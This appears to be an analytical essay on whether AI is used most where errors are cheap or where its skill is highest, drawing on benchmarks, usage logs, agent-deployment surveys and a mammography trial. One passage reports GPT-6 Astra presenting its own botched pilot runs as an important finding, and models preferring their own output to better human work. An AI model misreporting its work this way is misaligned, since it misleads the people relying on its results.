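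The remaining 0.14% may include much of the difficult work. The accounting software company DualEntry reported a similar divide in *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, where models scored above 90% on structured tasks but only 50–62% on complex workflows. A routine entry is easier for AI than a judgement about whether a donor has released restricted funds, and it also does less harm if it's wrong. A company that automates routine entries but reviews such judgements could be doing so for either reason.

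Expense coding and fraud scoring help to separate the two. General-purpose models have started to replace people at coding expenses even though they still get about one in five wrong, and fraud software has run unattended for three decades even though most of its alarms may be false. In both cases, mistakes are easy to correct, which makes up for limited skill. Closing the books is different. In AccountingBench, the models' errors grew large enough to be material, although an accountant could have reversed every one of them. Making those errors easier to undo would help only if someone noticed them, which takes much of the accounting judgement that the models lacked.

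## Whether AI is used most where errors are cheap

Companies let AI post accounting entries that they can correct later, but keep people involved in payments that they can't reverse. If the consequences of errors explain this difference, then in other kinds of work too, when AI is equally skilled at two tasks, people should use it more and supervise it less on the one where errors are less serious. The evidence comes from ratings of computing tasks, interviews with companies and logs of what people ask AI to do.

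### Ratings of computing tasks

Chawla and colleagues had six AI models score 609 tasks from computing occupations for the savings AI would bring (reward) and the harm it might add (risk). They compared these scores with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They call tasks with high reward and medium risk the "sweet spot" for people working with AI. Ten tasks account for most of the Claude conversations that match these occupations, and eight of the ten are in the sweet spot.

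| Risk level | Tasks | High-reward tasks | Tasks in Claude's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74 | 39 | 1 |
| Medium | 461 | 233 | 9 |
| High | 74 | 1 | 0 |

The top ten tasks are weak evidence that risk matters. None is high-risk, but only 12% of all tasks are, so ten picked at random would include none 27% of the time. Low-risk tasks also make up 12% of the total, and only one is in the top ten, although people should favour them if they use AI most where errors do little harm. Reward predicts use much better than risk does. Nine of the top ten are high-reward, compared with 45% of all tasks, and chance alone would produce that less than 1% of the time.

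But reward isn't the same as skill. The researchers told the models to allow for the cost of catching and fixing errors when scoring reward, so costly errors can lower a task's reward as well as raise its risk. This may be why only one of the 74 high-risk tasks is high-reward. The researchers also reserved the top risk scores for errors that experts can't easily detect, so a task could score high because its errors do a lot of harm or because they are hard to spot.

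The biggest weakness is that language models supplied the ratings. Their average risk scores for the same tasks ranged from 2.22 for Qwen3-80B to 3.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six human experts reviewed 90 of the tasks and agreed with 93% of the risk scores and 97% of the reward scores. But the experts saw the models' scores and a summary of the models' reasons before answering, which probably made them more likely to agree. The researchers also compared 144 tasks with an earlier survey of workers and experts. Reward minus risk was lower for tasks that workers said involved more uncertainty, but it had no clear relationship with experts' ratings of how far AI could automate the task.

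The same method gives odd results in law and healthcare, where risk exceeded reward in 99 of 108 occupations. Lawyers were among the 99, although in Anthropic's interviews they were the most likely to report that AI had actually helped their decisions. The two scales have no common unit, so a risk of 4 and a reward of 3 don't mean that AI does more harm than good.

A better test might compare AI use with ratings from O*NET, the US government database of occupations that supplied the 609 tasks. O*NET also rates how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that was hard to correct. Using these ratings would avoid relying on AI models' opinions of risk. But the ratings cover whole occupations, so they couldn't separate a bookkeeper's expense coding from their wire transfers.

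Chawla and colleagues also argue that risk will stay uneven as AI's skill improves, because some of it comes from attackers. Most of the models flagged misuse by malicious people as a risk for 12% of the low-risk tasks, 77% of the medium-risk ones and all of the high-risk ones. The ratings come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the risk will persist, but there is good reason to expect it to. If the invoice model's error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, losses from ordinary mistakes fall by 90%. A fraudster who tries different fake invoices at random might then need about 330 attempts to find one that works instead of 33, but can reuse it until somebody notices. If the attempts cost almost nothing, the lower error rate protects the company much less than the model's test scores suggest.

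### How companies deploy agents

Companies' own accounts are more useful here because they include reasons. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built AI agents and a survey of 306 people who work on them, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about agents already in service or in a pilot.

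Reliability was the main obstacle. When asked about their top challenge, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to serve many users, so the survey doesn't isolate reliability, but interviewees also cited reliability.

The researchers then asked how agents get into service if they aren't reliable, and found that teams limit the harm an error can do. One team's agent investigates faults in a live system that it can read but not change, so the worst it can do is give an engineer a misleading bug report. Others let agents make changes only in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, and run automatic checks before any change reaches the real system. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox.

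Teams also said they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is usually nearby. About 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served employees, and 40% served outside customers. Releasing to employees first is close to what the error-cost explanation predicts, since teams choose where to use the same agent based partly on how much harm its mistakes would do. But the nearby expert also makes errors easier to catch, so the choice doesn't separate the effect of error cost from that of easier checking.

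Limits on autonomy are harder to interpret. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. A team might set such a limit because errors would have serious consequences, or because the agent is bad at long tasks, where small error rates per step compound.

Finance and banking was one of the most common fields, at 44% of the agents, just behind technology at 48%. (Respondents could choose more than one field.) So a field where some errors are very expensive can still adopt AI early, if companies choose the right tasks and add enough safeguards. Finance's share may be too high, because four of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the survey spread partly through professional networks.

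The study covers only agents that reached users, so it shows more about how companies make agents usable than about which tasks they avoid. It can't compare these agents with projects that companies rejected because an error would have been too damaging. Respondents could also skip questions. Only 31 answered the one about how they evaluate their agents, and 74% of those relied on people to check the output.

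### Records of use

Usage logs cover far more activity but don't record people's reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Few kinds of action scored high on both scales.

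That fits the error-cost explanation, but it could also happen if risk had no effect on autonomy. If 5% of actions were risky, 20% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be both. The low share of irreversible actions is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and human programmers also spend most of the day on changes that are easy to undo.

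Some of the individual scores fit the prediction. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks on computer systems scored 1.1 and 8.0. Others don't, such as trading cryptocurrency for profit, which scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. That risk score seems low for an activity that can lose money quickly. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and suspects that many of the riskiest actions it found were security tests.

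Supervision also fell as tasks became more complex. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. If errors on complex tasks are more serious, one would expect supervision to rise. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Checking then takes more effort, which can outweigh the extra protection it provides.

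Having a person involved doesn't guarantee that most errors will be caught either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour at each decision, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Each decision had more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a company that counts such decisions as human oversight may be getting less independent judgement than it thinks.

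In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations from chat and its Cowork app by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and personal guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Most of this is text that somebody can read before acting on it.

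People also ask AI about subjects where mistakes can have serious consequences. At weekends, use shifts from business correspondence towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The day before the US tax deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. So people don't use AI only where errors matter little, although they may limit the harm by treating its answers as a starting point. For example, a wrong answer about a tax deduction does little harm until somebody files a return based on it.

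How much people delegate to AI varies for reasons that have little to do with how much harm an error would do. The typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. More capable models handle a larger share of Claude Code sessions, but people still left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet models. The blog posts were similar, and so presumably were the consequences of a bad one, which suggests that product design affects how much people delegate.

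Delegation has not risen steadily as models improved. The Decoder reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users gave an instruction and Claude completed it without follow-up questions fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in the January 2026 edition. In that edition, users mostly handed the task to Claude in 45% of conversations and worked on it with Claude in 52%. These shares can shift when the mix of users changes, even if no individual changes their habits. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) noted that signups since about February had brought in more casual users.

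In the January edition, Anthropic also estimated Claude's success rate and found that it was lower for tasks that would take a person longer. If people delegate less on long tasks, the reason could be this lower success rate, even if errors on those tasks are also more serious. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare tasks with similar success rates but errors of different severity.

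### Learning where AI is reliable

People can also avoid a useful AI because they don't know which tasks it does well. The economist Joshua Gans studies this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line and estimates the answers in between. Its expected error is largest in the middle of a long gap between these points.

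Users' tasks fall in long gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with one span of two metres and another of eight. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the longer one. Weighted by distance, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that samples every gap equally makes the AI look more reliable than it is for a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line. A test with the same mix of tasks as the user avoids this bias.

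If there are λ known points per unit of distance, the average squared error on a random task is 1/(3λ). Let q be the squared error at which an answer stops being worth using. It is high when errors are cheap or easy to check. A user who can't tell good tasks from bad ones has to accept the AI for all of them or none, and should accept it only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

This is another version of the reliability threshold. If errors become ten times as harmful, q falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the AI needs ten times as many known points to be worth using.

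A user who can see where the AI is reliable does much better than one who can't. Suppose the AI is exactly at the threshold, so that using it for everything gains nothing on average. By Gans's formulas, an informed user would give it about 61% of tasks and gain 34% as much overall as from an AI that was always right. If errors did ten times as much harm, an uninformed user would reject the AI, but an informed user would still give it about 7% of tasks.

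Users have to learn where the AI is reliable by trying it and checking the results. Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks vary in many ways, and that users may miss improvements in areas they have learned to avoid. High error costs probably make this worse by making experiments expensive. Suppose a company stopped using AI for handwritten invoices after an early model misread several. A newer model might read them perfectly, but the company won't find out unless it runs a trial in which a clerk checks every result. Low use would then reflect the cost of past errors, even if the current model makes almost none.

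The model is purely theoretical, and the users in it respond only to their own costs and information. But some of Anthropic's data fit it. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks like people learning when to leave the agent alone and when to step in, and it is unlikely that their errors just became less serious. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who trusted the agent less gave up early, or because users took time to change the default setting, which requires approval for every action.

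People may also react to errors less strongly than a simple calculation would suggest. In Anthis and colleagues' preregistered experiment with the diagram tool, raising the error rate from 10% to 50% cut participants' expected earnings by 44% but lowered their average bid for the tool by only 22%. If people at work behave similarly, how much they use AI will depend only weakly on how reliable it is.

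### Other explanations for the pattern

Even if AI is used less where errors do more harm, regulation could be responsible, because rules tend to be strictest there. A hospital might leave a decision to a doctor because the law requires it, even if an AI would decide just as well. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to limit what their agents did to comply with security rules and work with existing systems.

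Liability is harder to separate from error cost, because legal damages are part of that cost for whoever pays them. But legal damages don't always match the harm. A company might avoid AI where mistakes do little harm but customers are likely to sue, and use it freely where mistakes do more harm to people who are unlikely to sue.

Access to data also affects where AI is used. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that rules against sharing sensitive data had kept them from using outside companies' models. Regulated fields also have little public data, and teams spent months collecting and labelling their own examples to test their agents. Such fields would probably adopt AI later even if mistakes had minor consequences.

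The most important alternative explanation is that AI may be better at the tasks people use it for most. This is hard to rule out for software. Automated tests catch many errors before they do harm, and they help users learn what an agent can do. They also give developers a clear signal for training models, which probably makes the models better at programming than at work without such tests. The concentration of agents in software therefore fits the error-cost explanation, Gans's model and a difference in skill.

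Usage counts also depend on how much of each task there is to do. Suppose an office worker writes 40 emails a day and approves two payments, and lets AI handle 10% of each. The logs will contain 20 times as many emails as payments, even though the worker is equally willing to use AI for both. A fair comparison would need the total number of emails and payments, including those done without AI. It would also need to track what happens to the AI's output, because an agent that appears to act alone may have a person reviewing its work in another program.

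A company could test the effect of error costs by changing them while keeping the agent and the task the same. For example, it could hold a random half of its payments for a day so staff could cancel bad ones, and tell staff in advance which payments would be held. If staff then let the agent handle many more of the held payments without reviewing them first, the agent's skill, the regulations and the available data couldn't explain the difference, since they would be the same for both halves.

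## How much of the unevenness is a difference in skill

Holding some payments for a day changes the cost of an error while the task stays the same. Benchmarks vary the task and keep the cost of an error roughly constant. A wrong answer on an algebra test or a spreadsheet test harms nobody, so error costs can't explain why AI passes one and fails the other. If people find the two tests equally hard, the AI's skill is uneven.

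### Different kinds of work at the same threshold

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates models' time horizons at 50% success on benchmarks from several fields. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, science questions and mathematics contests. In visual computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites), their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

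People don't find these computer tasks hard. On OSWorld, one of the two tests METR used, people needed a median of about 112 seconds per task and completed about 73% of them, according to an older comparison by the research group Epoch AI. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators found that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on the other test, WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

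A gap in horizons implies a gap in success rates on tasks of equal length. With the slope that METR assumed for OSWorld, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so a 50-fold gap in horizons means a 30-fold gap in odds. For example, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon in computer use would complete about 97% of two-minute software tasks (30 successes per failure) but only 50% of two-minute computer tasks (one success per failure). Horizon gaps of 40 and 100 times correspond to 24-fold and 54-fold gaps in odds.

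The actual difference in odds may be much smaller. Fithian found that the difficulty of software tasks for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. If it doesn't change at all over that range, and METR's slope holds above it, the same model's odds on two-minute software tasks are only about three to one. A curve fitted with that flat stretch would probably be steeper above 30 minutes, which would put the odds between three to one and 30 to one. METR also had only overall scores for OSWorld, and warns that the result for any one benchmark is noisy. But the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in skill.

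More recent models seem much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These scores come from a different version of the test and aren't time horizons, so they don't show whether the gap with software has narrowed. In the 2025 data, horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were about two years behind. If horizons double every four months, a two-year lag makes the software horizon 64 times as long, which is in the middle of the range METR measured. If both kept doubling at that pace, the ratio between them would stay the same even as agents became good enough for most everyday computer work.

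Other gaps were widening. Horizons on mathematics contests doubled about every three months, while those for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months. At those rates, the mathematics horizons would grow about 16-fold in a year and the driving horizons about 1.5-fold. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Skill also varies within a single field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but succeeded at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), an 11-fold difference in the odds of success. People would probably find the coding harder too, so only part of the difference is jaggedness.

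The gap between tidy and messy versions of similar work may be just as large. When Naam matched estimates model by model, METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. But some of that gap may reflect stricter standards rather than lower skill, if the companies' staff counted a task as a success only when they could use the result.

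Models are also uneven in different ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The cost of an error is the same whichever model makes it, so error costs can't explain why one model leads in mathematics and another in software.

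### Work that requires judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models did worse on tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

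A bad evaluation design, like a bad idea in brainstorming, wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time. The reliability threshold should therefore be low, and AI would be useful even if most of its designs were poor. METR's staff found no useful designs at all, which suggests that AI lacks skill at designing evaluations.

The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar was lower than the one METR's researchers would use, but models are improving at this task either way.

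The result for philosophical arguments is harder to interpret because there is no objective answer key. METR (2026) had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same test. If so, a model can lose points by disagreeing with the raters even when its view is defensible.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on a wider range of its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that every one of those outputs would have needed revision or been unacceptable if a human had produced it.

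The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Mistakes like this can do a lot of harm if somebody publishes them. They did none in the test, but they were still mistakes regardless of the consequences.

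Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met its standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor at checking their own work.

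The tests make AI look somewhat weaker than it is, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models can already do. It removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Usually succeeding is good enough for this task, because somebody can check a chart at a glance and redo it in a minute.

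### The consultant experiment

The best-known evidence of jaggedness is an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants using GPT-4, then the leading model, completed 12% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

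In another task, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The notes contained details that changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84% of consultants without AI gave the right answer, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

None of the work affected a real client, so the difference came from the AI's skill and the consultants' checking. GPT-4 tended to get the brand question wrong, and many consultants accepted its answer. But about 65% were right, so many others must have worked out the answer themselves or overruled the AI. The researchers chose the task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result can't show how common such tasks were. It is also weak evidence of which tasks today's models would fail.

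### Cases that cross the pattern

Error costs do not explain all of the unevenness. There are clear cases where AI looks weak even though mistakes do little harm, and others where it looks strong even though they do a lot.

Patel described two cases of the first kind in his October 2025 interview with Karpathy. He had tried to get models to pick good clips from transcripts of his podcast. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who works on tools for learning, had tried many ways to get models to write good flashcards, including giving them examples and training them further, but was never satisfied with the results. A bad clip or flashcard takes seconds to reject. If a good flashcard saves two minutes of writing and a bad one wastes ten seconds, the reliability threshold is about 8%.

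The difficulty of checking doesn't explain these failures either, because Patel and Matuschak could quickly tell that the output was bad. So the models lacked skill, at least by these two people's standards, though many students might have been happy with the same flashcards.

Those models are old, and today's may do better. The closest recent evidence is Epoch AI's graphic design task, which also depends on matching somebody's taste. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's style, and it still produced a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple one. This suggests that the problem Patel described remains, though it doesn't show that current models would fail at flashcards.

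Physical work is a simpler example. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at only about two minutes. The worst likely outcome is a broken mug or a minor burn, and anyone can tell whether the coffee is bad by tasting it.

Screening for breast cancer is an exception in the other direction, since a missed cancer can kill. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), which reports these results, found no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

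AI can be useful here even though errors are serious, partly because radiologists also miss many cancers. Out of 1,000 cancers, two radiologists without AI would miss about 262, and radiologists with AI about 195. When errors are very serious, AI has to be about as reliable as the people it replaces. In this case it didn't have to reach that level by itself, because radiologists still decided whom to call back. The AI sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed one reader instead of two, and marked suspicious areas.

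The trial therefore shows that the AI had real skill at reading scans, and that the radiologists used it well enough to benefit. It doesn't show that the AI could screen women unsupervised. In the earlier pilot study, radiologists were right only 28% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Radiologists may have made similar mistakes in the trial, but the extra cancers the AI helped find outweighed them.

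Mathematical proofs are another exception, since a false proof can do great damage but AI is extremely useful for finding proofs. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's Olympiad for school students, including one that only five contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

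Lean's checker nearly eliminates the error cost here. People still need to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. The checker can reject any number of bad proofs, but the AI still needs the skill to find a good one.

| Case | Error cost | Ease of checking | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips and flashcards (2025) | Low | Easy | Lack of skill |
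| Making coffee (2025) | Low | Easy | Lack of skill |
| Designing AI evaluations | Low | Needs an expert | Lack of skill |
| Mammography with AI | High | Hard | Skill, with radiologists still deciding |
| Proofs in Lean | High | Almost automatic | Skill and checking together |

These cases show that the strong reading is incomplete, since error costs can't explain why AI fails at flashcards. They are poor evidence of how often skill matters more than error cost, because people remember them for being surprising.

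### Comparing the ranges

It is fairer to judge the effects of skill and error costs by how much each varies across all tasks. Unchecked AI is useful when its odds of success exceed L/V, the error cost divided by the value of a right output. If L/V varies enormously while the odds are similar for most tasks, error costs will determine where AI is useful, and in the reverse case skill will.

Suppose AI's odds of success range from 3 to 1 up to 90 to 1 (75% to 98.9%), a 30-fold difference, while L/V ranges from 0.1 to 1,000, a 10,000-fold difference. Suppose also that tasks are spread evenly over both ranges on a logarithmic scale, and that the odds are unrelated to L/V. AI is then useful on every task with L/V below 3 and on none with L/V above 90. The second column of the table swaps the two ranges.

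| | L/V varies more | Skill varies more |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 3 to 90 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| L/V | 3 orders of magnitude above 1 and one below | 3 to 90 |
| Tasks where AI is useful | 55% | 45% |
| Tasks that L/V alone decides | 63% | None |
| Tasks that skill alone decides | None | 63% |
| Tasks that depend on both | 37% | 37% |

In the first column, someone who knew only the error cost and value of each task could tell for 63% of the tasks whether AI was useful. In the second, someone who knew only the AI's success rates could do the same. The numbers are illustrative, and real tasks won't be spread so evenly.

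The position of the ranges matters as well as their width. If L/V ran from 0.0001 to 1, it would still vary 10,000-fold, but an AI with odds of at least 3 to 1 would be useful for every task. Error costs would then create no unevenness in whether AI was worth using.

The method also fails if skill and error cost are related. If AI's odds of success fall steadily as L/V rises, for example, a researcher could predict perfectly where AI is useful from either number alone, and data on use couldn't show which one explains the pattern.

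METR's gap between software and computer-use tasks corresponds to a 24- to 54-fold difference in the odds of success, and the odds differ 11-fold between OpenAI's two kinds of research task. In the cryptocurrency accounting test, models got 97.8% of amounts and 56.3% of main accounts right, a 35-fold difference in odds. A 30-fold range therefore seems plausible for office work, although some of these differences are between tasks that people also find unequally hard.

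The full range could be much wider. If horizons vary 10,000-fold across all valuable tasks, which is consistent with METR's "several orders of magnitude", and the slope METR assumed for OSWorld applies, the odds of success on tasks of equal length vary about 2,900-fold. Benchmarks may also miss tenfold differences in odds where success rates are very high, because they are too small to measure such rates.

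Much less is known about L/V. The emails and invoices in the earlier example differ 1,000-fold, but those prices are invented. One of METR's main researchers thinks some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of at least 98%, which implies an L/V of about 49. METR also notes that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 on freelance programming jobs was not significantly correlated with their price. Price is a rough measure of V, so value varied here without a matching change in skill.

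Checking is a third factor, and it may vary more than the other two. If checking catches 95% of errors, the number of correct outputs per harmful error rises 20-fold, and an automatic proof checker can raise it almost without limit.

To replace the invented ranges with real ones, researchers would need a representative sample of tasks. For each task, they would have to record what a right output is worth, what an error costs (including rare disasters), how often AI succeeds and what share of errors people catch. Benchmarks provide only the success rates, and the ratings from O*NET and from Chawla and colleagues are too coarse to supply the error costs.

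### Whether error tolerance creates skill

AI may become more skilled at tasks where mistakes do little harm, because companies can release it early for those tasks and use what they learn from millions of users to improve it. Where mistakes are serious, companies have to wait, so they have fewer chances to improve it.

Suppose two models start with the same error rate. One drafts a million emails a month, and the other pays 1,000 invoices a month in a closely supervised trial. If error rates fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks handled, the email model's error rate will eventually be about 1/32 of the invoice model's. A benchmark would show a large difference in skill, although that difference began as a difference in error cost. This assumes that users report the errors, that developers can use the reports, and that what the email model learns doesn't help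 the invoice model.

If this happens often, the strong reading is too optimistic in predicting that AI will become useful for payments as soon as they are made reversible. Companies would have to use the AI on reversible payments for a while before its skill rose.

However, there is only weak evidence that AI becomes more skilled at a task because mistakes in it are tolerated. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. It notes that AI companies deliberately targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) because computers can verify the answers. METR also notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily improve models on them. Both explanations depend on answers being easy to check, whether or not mistakes would be serious in real use.

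The cases above suggest that models' skill at a task depends more on whether developers can check the output automatically than on how well the task tolerates errors. Models were poor at writing flashcards, which tolerate errors very well but whose quality developers can't check automatically. They became excellent at finding mathematical proofs, because a computer can check a proof, even though proofs tolerate no errors. A model can also make millions of mistakes in training without harming anyone, as long as its developers can simulate the task. Error tolerance in the real world should therefore matter most for things developers can't simulate, such as what a particular editor likes or how customers react to a refusal.

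High error costs can increase an AI's skill because they make each additional nine of reliability worth more to its developer, as with Waymo's cars. Whether tolerance for errors raises or lowers skill overall therefore depends on the task, and existing data don't show which effect is more common.

### An experiment that varies both

Researchers could measure the direct effects of skill and error cost by varying them separately in one experiment. METR piloted part of this method in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, differences between tasks couldn't have caused the result.

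The same design could assign people to different stakes. Researchers might choose 20 kinds of office task that people do about equally well and measure how often an AI agent succeeds at each. Participants would then decide, task by task, whether to let the agent do the work, check its output or do the work themselves. They would start with $100, earn $1 for each right output and lose an assigned amount, between 10 cents and $10, for each wrong one. The stakes would vary 100-fold, compared with threefold in Johnson's study of invented diseases.

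Suppose an agent succeeds 97% of the time at task A and 75% of the time at task B. Its odds of success are about 32 to 1 on A and 3 to 1 on B.

| | An error costs $1 | An error costs $10 | An error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Useful | Useful | Not useful |
| Task B | Useful | Not useful | Not useful |

Each row is one task, so error cost varies across the rows and skill varies down the columns. The difference in skill determines whether the agent is useful when an error costs $10, but not when it costs $1 or $100. Researchers who tested only one error cost could therefore conclude that skill was all-important or irrelevant, depending on the cost they chose.

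If the strong reading is right, participants will use the agent about equally on all 20 tasks at any given level of stakes, and much less as the stakes rise. If skill matters more, they will keep using it for the same few tasks at every level. If the middle reading is right, use will differ most between tasks at intermediate stakes.

Researchers should give the agent identical instructions at every level, because an agent told that a mistake costs $10 might work more carefully, which would change its skill along with the stakes. They should also give a random half of the participants an automatic tool that flags likely errors. Otherwise, the agent would look skilled at tasks whose errors are merely easy to spot.
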